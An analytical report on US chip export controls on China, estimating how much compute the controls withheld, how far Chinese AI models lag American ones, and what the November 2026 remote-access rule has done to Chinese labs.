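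Chinese companies' spending offers another way to estimate how much computing power China would have had without the controls, but the result depends entirely on the year used. McGuire reports that in late 2025 American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. A seventh of that is 2 million, which is less than China already uses, so by this estimate the controls would have withheld almost nothing.

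But Chinese companies may be spending little because they cannot buy the chips, and McGuire thinks this is the main reason. If so, we can't tell from their current budgets what they would have bought without the controls. CSIS notes that before the controls, the leading Chinese firms spent nearly as much on data centres as the leading American ones. If they had kept pace, China might have bought about 45% of all American AI chips, the most extreme case that the Institute for Progress considers. China would then have had slightly more compute than the United States.

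In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his December 2025 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Gregory Allen argued that without the Biden administration's chip controls, it is "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. As evidence that compute held China back, he quoted a Tencent executive who named compute as the company's most severe problem. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had likewise said that money had never been the company's problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were.

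Allen gave no figure for China's total compute, but the claim could hold even if that total were smaller than America's. China could have built a cluster of a million H100s by concentrating about a quarter of the 4.1 million it would have had in the baseline from Nvidia's old sales share. *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes the related argument that what matters is whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips, whatever the national total. If the government pooled scarce chips for a favoured laboratory, that laboratory's k could be much lower than the country's.

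The table compares these baselines, with the world's supply of American chips fixed at 20 million H100-equivalents and on the assumption that Chinese companies in an open market would have owned their chips instead of smuggling or renting them. The 904,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies supplied are added to every row except the one for current spending, which already covers every kind of chip.

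| Baseline | China's compute without controls | k, counting rented compute | k, chips in China only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese spending as in late 2025 | 2.0 million | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 26% of Nvidia's sales | 4.1 million | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's sales | 6.5 million | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 45% of all American AI chips | 9.9 million | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Current spending is the wrong baseline because it gives a k below 1, which would mean that the controls had increased China's compute. The other baselines give a k between 1.4 and 3.5 once rented chips are included. Over two years, with an α of 0.5, that range corresponds to a delay of about 3.5 to 10 months in reaching the same level. The fivefold cut in the earlier illustration is realistic only if China rents very little compute and would otherwise have bought as much as the United States. If China were renting the full 9 million chips that King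 calculates, it would already have more compute than in any of these baselines.

I would not put much weight on the last row.

Chinese demand for AI was also weaker than American demand. Corvino estimates that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much AI through paid interfaces as American ones. But every row of the table uses China's actual chip production. Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers might be as good as the world's best, or close to it, if they had been able to buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. If so, the table understates how much computing power all the controls together have kept from China.

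The controls also cut China's supply of new chips more deeply than its accumulated stock. The Institute for Progress projected that American chipmakers would produce 26 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and that if exports were banned, China would smuggle in 4% of them and make about 630,000 of its own. In the three purchasing cases, k for chips made in 2026 is therefore 2.9, 4.7 or 7.4, before counting any rented compute. Using Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output would lower these values of k somewhat.

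### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

When President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would license H200 exports to China, several analysts calculated the effect of unrestricted sales. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has better memory. McGuire considered exports of 3 million H200s in 2026, about 9% of the computing power Nvidia would produce that year. These would have given China more new computing power in one year than its own factories could produce annually until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had split the chips equally, each would have received 750,000, enough for a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

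Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China would. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how much China bought and whether American companies learned to use the Blackwell chips' faster, less precise arithmetic. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites the same institute's estimate that China would probably buy more than 2 million chips in a year if it could.

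ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 20,000 H200s between them by August 2026. American rules do not deserve credit for the whole difference between that and 2 or 3 million. King reports that the licences allowed up to 75,000 chips per customer. Four large buyers could therefore have imported 300,000, so the cap does not explain why so few arrived. No public figures show how much of the shortfall came from slow American reviews and how much from Beijing's restrictions.

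Beijing had already restricted imports of a weaker chip, the H20, after the United States lifted its own restrictions on it in July 2025. McGuire argued that Chinese companies were so short of compute that this was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. The Institute for Progress likewise expected such restrictions to be brief or limited. Beijing's later restriction of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, counts against both predictions. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a real debate within China, in which supporters of buying argued that Chinese AI would otherwise fall significantly behind.

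Beijing's refusal makes it harder to credit American rules even for keeping out the chips they did forbid. If China would have turned away most of a larger shipment, a stricter American limit withheld little. A defender of the controls could reply that earlier American restrictions taught Beijing not to depend on American chips. Allen gives some support for this. After the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its supply chain, before any significant controls applied to YMTC itself. If so, the refusal was an indirect effect of policy since 2018, not of the 2026 licensing rules, which permitted the sales.

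### Where the chips went instead

CSIS argues that manufacturing capacity, rather than demand, has limited Nvidia's sales since 2022. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, said that he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive for chips over dinner. The chips China did not get therefore went to other buyers, mostly American ones.

Counting legal purchases, smuggling and rentals, China uses about 1.9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that American designers have sold. Under the baseline in which it would have bought 3.2 million, the controls moved about 1.3 million to other users, giving them 7.5% more compute. Under the 9 million baseline, other users have 64% more. If these gains last two years, the shortfall formula, again with an α of 0.5, gives developers outside China a gain of about three weeks in the smaller case and four and a half months in the larger. The controls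 may therefore have widened the American lead by speeding up the world frontier as well as slowing China.

The formula assumes that the extra chips were spread evenly among users. The leading laboratories might have outbid everyone else for scarce chips, leaving smaller customers without. In that case, the controls reduced the leading laboratories' computing power by less than these figures suggest.

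The effect also depends on whether manufacturers could have expanded production. The Institute for Progress considers a case in which China buys 26% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make in 2026. It calculates that the United States would still acquire 4 times as much new compute as China if Nvidia could make replacements for its other customers, and 3.3 times as much if it could not. Replacing the chips is difficult in the short run because chips for China and America require the same limited supply of memory, silicon wafers and packaging capacity. Over several years, Chinese orders might have paid for more factories, and other buyers would then have lost less.

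The same reallocation applies to chipmaking tools. Allen quotes the chief financial officer of ASML, a maker of lithography machines, as saying that the company forecasts its sales from global demand for wafers, regardless of where they are made. Advanced machines that Chinese factories could not buy went to the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe, while China bought more of the older kinds. Because new factories take years to affect the supply of AI chips, any gain for developers outside China would come well after the gain from the redirected chips.

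## The gap between Chinese and American models, and how much of it the controls explain

Estimates of China's lag published in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months. They differ partly because analysts use different tests and partly because they convert scores into dates in different ways.

### From scores to months

Most analysts measure the gap by taking the follower's best score and finding the date when the leader first had a model that good. Raschka (2026) does this for open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

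Because models come out weeks or months apart, a lag measured this way grows by a day every day, then drops when the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in early November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither model had changed. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had sold access to the model since 23 October. Counting from that date gives a lag of 52 days.

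The gap is also hard to measure because the leader rarely has a model with exactly the follower's score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) therefore gives a range. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Kimi K3 falls between a weaker OpenAI model released 5.3 months before it and a stronger one released 4.4 months before it. American developers passed Kimi K3's level sometime between those two releases, so the gap is between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

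Another method fits a smooth curve through each country's best models and measures the distance between the curves in months. The result depends less on the timing of any single release, and for Kimi K3 it is 6.1 months. But smoothing also hides sudden changes of pace, so if Kimi K3 marks a real acceleration in China, 6.1 months overstates the gap.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. By this generous rule, open models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. If the best estimate of the open model's score has to be higher than the leader's, the lag is six months.

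A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. On Epoch AI's index, the best American score rose from 126 to 130 between March 2023 and June 2024, then by another 20 points over the next 14 months. A four-point gap therefore meant a lag of more than a year in the first period and less than three months in the second.

Policymakers may care more about the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. In July 2026 scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview. The lag may therefore have been only six or seven months, though this estimate relies on a different index from the forecast.

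### The measurements

Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average over every day since 2023. For each day, Epoch AI counts back to the last date when the best American model was no more than one point better than that day's best Chinese model. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so analysts often use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between the countries. But the two gaps can differ. Open models trailed closed ones by an average of only three months between January 2023 and October 2025, probably because Western models such as Meta's Llama led the open field for much of that time.

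Two government institutes run their own tests. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves. In its statistical model, an AI model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A fit to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, about level with GPT-5, which is eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February in cybersecurity.

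Britain's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on 70 short exercises and almost seven on long simulated attacks, though the second figure is based on fewer tests. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model in cybersecurity six to seven months behind in October 2026.

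| Source | Follower | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open models | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
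| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis's main index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |

### Why the figures disagree

Even a single Chinese model, Kimi K3, can appear level with the best American models or far behind them, depending on the measure. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, in the text ranking of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. In the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models at attacking a simulated network. Users' preferences reflect how well a model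 handles ordinary requests, and two models can handle those equally well even if only one can complete a long, difficult task.

Artificial Analysis's main index has a similar slant. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of it, and scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness more than general ability.

Developers can also train their models towards public tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. It scored 90% on a public science test, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it did not choose them based on how DeepSeek scored. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found open models further behind on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones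 (4 to 6 months).

Easy tests also hide differences between models. GLM-5.2 outscored Mythos Preview 98% to 95% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, but Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high on the private software test.

All these figures date each model from when it became available outside the company that made it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, and scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the true lag. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but American companies have had stronger reasons to hold theirs back.

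The private tests measure general ability better, and they suggest that Chinese models were around six to eight months behind American ones in the first half of 2026. The gap may have narrowed since then, but the three-month figure for December comes from a single index.

### Whether the lag widened after each tightening

The natural test of the controls is to compare the lag before and after them. Epoch AI's series starts in January 2023, three months after the first rules, so it has no data from before the controls. But chip controls take one to two years to affect new models, so they had little effect on the Chinese models of 2023, which can serve as a rough baseline.

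By that baseline, the lag shrank under the controls. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, finds that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released it. A month later, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind on Raschka's index. The lag probably shrank because Chinese companies had started late on large language models and were catching up for reasons unrelated to the controls, while American progress was slow after GPT-4. The 2022 rules also left a large loophole, since Chinese companies could still buy the H800 chip.

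The October 2023 revision closed that loophole. It should have affected models from late 2024 to late 2025, and the scores fit that timing. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese score was about 145 in both July and December 2025, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. By mid-December, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. This is the best evidence in the series that the controls widened the gap, although American companies were also expanding their compute very quickly.

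The restriction on the H20 in April 2025 should have started to affect models in spring 2026, but the lag was falling by then. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, 5.7 months after the first American model with a higher score on Epoch AI's index. The lag was 5.0 months for Kimi K2.6 in April and 4.4 months for Kimi K3 in July. This isn't strong evidence against the controls, because Washington lifted the restriction after three months and Chinese companies could rent chips abroad.

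So the lag widened after one tightening of the controls and narrowed after the other two. Chance or other causes could easily produce this pattern, since there are only three cases and American developers changed pace in the meantime.

### How much of the gap is compute

Training compute is a more direct measure. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. That is only about a quarter more than DeepSeek used for V3 a year earlier, while frontier training compute was growing fivefold a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 calculations, about 16 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking.

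If Moonshot's algorithms were as good as OpenAI's, having one-sixteenth of the compute would put it 8.4 months behind at current growth rates. Chinese models were about that far behind American ones in late 2025, so a lack of compute could explain the whole gap.

But the controls caused only part of the shortfall. If they cut China's compute by a factor of 1.4 to 3.5, as the purchasing baselines suggest, they explain 12% to 45% of a sixteenfold gap on a log scale, or one to four months of lag. Most of the rest would come from American companies spending more and concentrating more of their chips on a few large models.

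These shares are uncertain because a single laboratory may have lost more or less than the country as a whole, and because the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Epoch AI's equally speculative estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, is 1.5 × 10^25 calculations, which makes the shortfall about fourfold instead of sixteenfold. Yet Qwen3-Max scored no better than Kimi K2 Thinking, so more compute did not reliably produce a better Chinese model.

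### Other causes of the gap

Developers outside China show that access to chips is not enough to keep up with the frontier. Meta could buy any American chip, but its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 scored 139. The French company Mistral's Medium 3 scored 135 in May. In December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

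Meta's later results suggest the opposite. In April 2026 its new model, Muse Spark, scored 155, compared with 152 for Kimi K2.6 that month. Meta had gained 22 points in a year, while the best Chinese and American scores had each risen by about 12. A company with ample chips and money can evidently recover quickly from a poor position, and it is at least plausible that a well-run Chinese laboratory with the same resources would have done the same.

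The effect of the controls on the gap is hard to separate from the effect of having less money. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability. But a company without enough chips can't serve as many customers, so it earns less and attracts less investment. Some of the lag that seems to come from a shortage of capital may therefore be an indirect effect of the controls.

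According to scaling01, American laboratories also have more skilled researchers and better data. These advantages would probably leave China somewhat behind even in an open market.

Copying could make the gap understate the effect of the controls. Since about the autumn of 2025, leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's main index. scaling01 suggests several reasons, including distillation, training aimed at visible benchmarks, luck, and following being easier than leading. If a follower can copy most of what the leader does, its lag depends largely on how long copying takes, and could stay short even if a lack of chips had badly reduced its ability to make its own advances.

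### Setting the lag against the estimated delay

In the illustration, a fivefold cut in compute lasting two years caused a delay of 13.6 months, about twice the average observed lag. If both figures were right, Chinese developers would have led by 6.6 months without the controls. If the three-month lag of December 2026 is used instead of the average, they would have led by more than ten months.

China would then have gone from more than a year behind GPT-4 to a clear lead in just over two years. That is possible, but it seems much more likely that the true cut was smaller than fivefold, or that copying and other adaptation recovered much of the lost time.

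The table subtracts several estimates of the delay from the two observed lags, holding the American dates fixed. "Full copying" means that the restricted developer gets every algorithmic advance immediately.

| Assumed effect of the controls | Delay | China without controls, if the lag is 7 months | China without controls, if the lag is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold cut, no copying | 13.6 months | 6.6 months ahead | 10.6 months ahead |
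| 3.5-fold cut, no copying | 10 months | 3 months ahead | 7 months ahead |
| 3.5-fold cut, full copying | 3.8 months | 3.2 months behind | 0.8 months ahead |
| 1.4-fold cut, no copying | 3.5 months | 3.5 months behind | 0.5 months ahead |
| 1.4-fold cut, full copying | 1 month | 6 months behind | 2 months behind |

If China is now three months behind, then in four of the five rows it would be slightly or well ahead without the controls, so a small lag doesn't prove that they failed. Nor can we conclude that they worked just because a lag persists, since in the last row they account for only one month of the seven.

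The middle rows of the table, where the delay is roughly four months, seem the most plausible because Chinese developers copy a lot but not everything. If the chips that China could not buy also sped up American developers, the controls explain more of the gap than the table shows.

Years of lag data aren't enough to determine which row is right, because money, talent and copying all changed along with the supply of chips. A sudden change in access is a cleaner test because those other causes change more slowly.

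## What happened to Chinese labs when access tightened in 2026

The US rule of 19 November 2026 comes closer than any earlier control to a clean test of how much controls slow AI, because it covers compute that Chinese developers were already using. By ChinaTalk's count, rented chips made up over a third of China's compute.

### What the November rule requires

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's announcement. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, although the public can comment until January 2027. Its stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

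Suppliers, not their Chinese customers, must obtain the licence, wherever the data centre is. The rule also covers customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre starts serving such customers above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving them "face future export restrictions" if they miss the February deadline. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier deployments contestable, but a cloud company that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips has a strong reason to comply whatever a court might decide.

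The limit of about 760 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s, is low for training but fairly generous for experiments. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take a little over five months to do a training run the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's, and about seven years to do one the size of GPT-5's.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. A company like ByteDance can therefore keep renting chips for that part of its business, so model developers lose less compute than the total they rent.

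The same document requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made in foreign factories. These provisions affect future supply, so they can't have affected a model in November.

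### Delays that have happened and delays that insiders forecast

Most of the evidence comes from two news reports. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) is a Reuters story based on anonymous sources. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg broadcast with Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research.

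| Company | Happened or announced by late November 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 had not appeared in November as planned | Release in the first quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | No late model reported | Six months between major releases becomes 12 or more if all overseas compute goes |
| Tencent | Announced that its next model would be late | Slower development, by an unstated amount |
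| Alibaba | Announced that it would train its next model on Chinese chips | Slower cloud growth until 2028 |

Z.AI's delay is the only one with dates. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It then aimed for the end of the year, and one source said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. So about a month of the delay had other causes, and the rule might delay the launch by up to three more months, or longer if it slips past March.

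Some of the month's delay might have happened even without government restrictions, because developers often set optimistic schedules and miss them. Z.AI also released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, Z.AI may have lost little capability by missing its date for the larger model.

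Moonshot's figure depends on a condition that may never be met, because the bureau can grant licences and smaller rentals remain legal. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) calculates that a 12-month interval would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so the usual six-month interval would have put K4 in January 2027, which implies a delay of six months.

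We can use the shortfall formula to check whether a six-month delay is plausible. If the cut comes six months before the model is due, growth rates stay the same and α is 0.5, Moonshot would have to lose almost two-thirds of its compute to reach the intended level six months late. If it relied on rented chips only as much as China as a whole does, losing all of them would delay the model by about two and a half months, but Moonshot probably relies on them more. KIberblick cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. The forecast is therefore reasonable for a complete loss of access, but it's a poor guide to what will happen to other companies.

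Tencent's and Alibaba's own announcements are better evidence than anonymous remarks, but neither company estimated the delay in months. Alibaba's announcement is partly about its cloud business, which could grow more slowly while its models improve at the same pace. Sun expects specialist developers such as Z.AI and Moonshot to suffer most.

The reports disagree about DeepSeek. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies whose flagship models are stalling. Sun thinks DeepSeek could be better placed than its rivals because it has concentrated on efficient design and used Huawei chips for some of its training. Without a missed release date or a named model, there is little reason to count DeepSeek as delayed.

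Some forecasts are about lag instead of delay. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind competitors. That would be six months more than Raschka's figure for December, but only two months more than the average since 2023.

The cloud market reacted faster than the developers did. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of data from the research firm of that name, reports that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. At the price Tencent agreed with its Japanese supplier in 2025, that sum would pay for about 390,000 H100-equivalents, or 14% of the compute China had at the end of that year. Much of this was presumably capacity that customers had ordered but not begun to use. If so, the delays and cancellations slow future growth more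 than current work.

### The crackdown on distillation

In the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic were making their models harder to distil. One of Reuters' sources blamed increasingly effective safeguards for part of the delay to GLM-5.5. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot started using Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access.

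The timing suggests that distillation was the main reason Z.AI missed its November date. The rule that took effect on 19 November let existing services continue for 90 days, so it could hardly have delayed a model due that month unless cloud companies or Z.AI acted in advance.

Chinese labs had some warning. By 31 August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) had reported that restrictions might extend to remote use. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* described the drafting around the same time. Suppliers may have turned away new Chinese customers that autumn, which would have slowed training before the rule existed. Or developers may have rushed to use rented chips while they could, which would have brought some models forward and made the interval before the next ones look longer.

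The total delay from the two restrictions depends on whether the developer can solve both problems at once. Suppose losing distilled data delays a model by two months and losing compute delays it by three. If the developer has to collect the data before it can train, the total delay is five months. If it can solve both problems at once, the total is three months, so removing only the compute rule would save one month and removing only the safeguards would save nothing. We can't tell which case applies from news reports that attribute the whole delay to both causes together.

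Two companies, not the US government, decided to adopt the safeguards, so supporters of export controls can't count the delay from those safeguards as a result of the controls.

### What the executives' statements are worth

Chinese executives were complaining about chips long before November. Tencent's Wang Qi and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, the two Allen quoted to the Senate, were among them. Tencent's announcement fits Wang's complaint, although both came from Tencent.

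These people have reasons to exaggerate. They can blame a chip shortage for a late model, and cite it when asking Beijing for subsidies or permission to import chips. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba also answer to shareholders, who may forgive a delay caused by export controls more readily than one caused by a failed training run.

They also have reasons to play the problem down. Admitting that the controls hurt encourages the US government to keep them, and telling investors to expect slower growth can lower the share price. Liang had less need of an excuse than most because his own hedge fund was financing DeepSeek when he spoke, so his statement deserves more weight. But it also suited a company whose reputation depends on doing much with few chips.

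American speakers aren't neutral either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that China should keep access to his company's chips, and Nvidia would gain from the sales. Officials who wrote the rule want it to work, and OpenAI and Anthropic want their safeguards to get the credit. Reuters' sources are anonymous, so readers can't judge their motives.

Chinese executives' complaints about scarce chips, even if sincere, are weak evidence of how long the delay is, because American executives such as Oracle's Larry Ellison have complained too. It would be more useful to know how much worse the controls have made the shortage in China.

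Prices are harder to fake than statements, and a barrier that really keeps Chinese buyers away from foreign chips should raise prices inside China and lower them outside. EconoTimes reports that controlled chips have become more expensive inside China, but doesn't say when the rise began. The Business Times reports that renting an Nvidia B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and 7% less on a later date, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. But the price of one chip over a few weeks is weak evidence.

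### A comparison that could isolate the rule's effect

Economists often estimate the effect of a rule by comparing how outcomes changed for the people it affected and for similar people it did not. For the November rule, the comparison would be between developers that relied heavily on rented compute abroad and developers that didn't. Because of the distillation crackdown, it would need a second term:

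change in release interval = c + β × R + γ × D

R is the share of a developer's compute that it rented abroad before the rule, and D measures, from 0 to 1, how much it relied on distilling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The constant c accounts for changes that affected every developer, β is the effect of losing all rented compute, and γ is the effect of losing distillation.

If release intervals lengthened by one month at a developer that neither distilled nor rented, by three months at one that only distilled, and by five months at one that only rented, then c would be 1, γ would be 2 and β would be 4. If the effects add up, the interval would lengthen by seven months at a developer that did both. Comparing that developer with the one that did neither would give six months, which overstates the rule's four-month effect by half.

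Z.AI and Moonshot have apparently both rented foreign data centres and distilled other companies' models, so studying them alone can't separate the two effects. The most informative comparison would be between a company that rents a lot but distils little and one that does the opposite. DeepSeek may also be useful because it depends less on foreign data centres, but the rule could still affect it indirectly. If Alibaba and others turn to Chinese chips at the same time, DeepSeek will have to compete with them for the supply. The rule would then slow DeepSeek as well as the companies that rent abroad, and comparing them would understate its effect.

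Other changes in 2026 complicate the comparison. Legal H200 sales began and ended within the year. Quartz (2026) reports that the May guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries followed questions about whether they had been acquiring Blackwell chips in countries such as Malaysia. Smuggling also seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, according to EconoTimes, although smugglers may have become better at hiding it. Chips take one to two years to affect new models, so a fall in smuggling after mid-2025 would start to show at about the same time as the November rule.

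Release dates are public, but most of the other data are not. An analyst would need:

- each developer's compute by location, preferably from before late August 2026, when news of the rule got out
- the date on which each developer lost access, how much it lost, and which licences the bureau granted
- each developer's use of American models, which OpenAI and Anthropic could partly reconstruct from their own records
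- scores on private tests at fixed dates, because a developer can keep to its schedule by releasing a weaker model

The bureau did not say how much computing was involved when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). It should soon know more, since suppliers now have to investigate who owns their customers and existing providers must apply for licences by February. If some Chinese developers lose their data centres months before others, comparing those groups would be better than comparing developers before and after 19 November.

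Even with all of this, the sample would be tiny. Suppose each group has three developers, each with one release interval before the rule and one after, and intervals normally vary with a standard deviation of two months. The estimated difference between the groups would then have a standard error of 2.3 months. A six-month effect, the size of Moonshot's forecast, would be barely detectable, and a two-month effect would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Monthly scores would help, but models that developers began after losing access will mostly appear from the middle of 2027.

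## How restricted firms adapt, and how much delay that cancels

Comparing half a dozen Chinese AI developers can reveal only a very large effect. Earlier American controls covered hundreds or thousands of Chinese companies, and economists have used those controls to measure how companies respond when they lose access to foreign technology. A company that does more research after losing a supplier may regain some of the lost time, so these studies are relevant to the difference between gross and net delay.

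### Comparing restricted companies with unrestricted ones

Most of these studies use *difference-in-differences*, the method behind the comparison proposed for the November rule. In its simplest form, it subtracts the change at unrestricted companies from the change at restricted ones:

effect = (restricted after − restricted before) − (unrestricted after − unrestricted before)

If restricted companies went from 10 patents a year to 16, while similar unrestricted companies went from 10 to 13, the estimated effect of the restrictions is 3 extra patents a year, because the other 3 would have come anyway.

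*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) sets out three conditions for a valid comparison between restricted and unrestricted companies. Companies must not change their behaviour before the control begins. The two groups would have to have followed parallel trends without the control. Each kind of restricted company needs unrestricted counterparts. The control must also not affect the unrestricted companies. If the chips that one company can't buy go to another, the comparison counts the second company's gain as part of the first company's loss.

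Nobody can observe whether the two groups' trends would have stayed parallel without the export control, so economists check whether they were parallel before it. This check can miss real differences, so the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) also confirmed that its two groups started from similar levels.

### The 2007 rule on military uses

In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Its draft a year earlier had covered 77 product codes, but after public comments and a review, the bureau dropped 18 and kept 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows Chinese manufacturers from 2000 to 2013 and compares those that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with those that had imported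 only the dropped ones.

The rule cut affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% and their imports of those goods from the whole world by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. The same companies raised their R&D spending by 49.1%, filed 41.3% more patents and had 30.4% more active inventors. Patents in the controlled technologies rose by 65.1% and patents in other fields by 41.6%, which suggests that the companies both tried to replace the missing parts and redesigned their products. The increase in patenting lasted at least six years.

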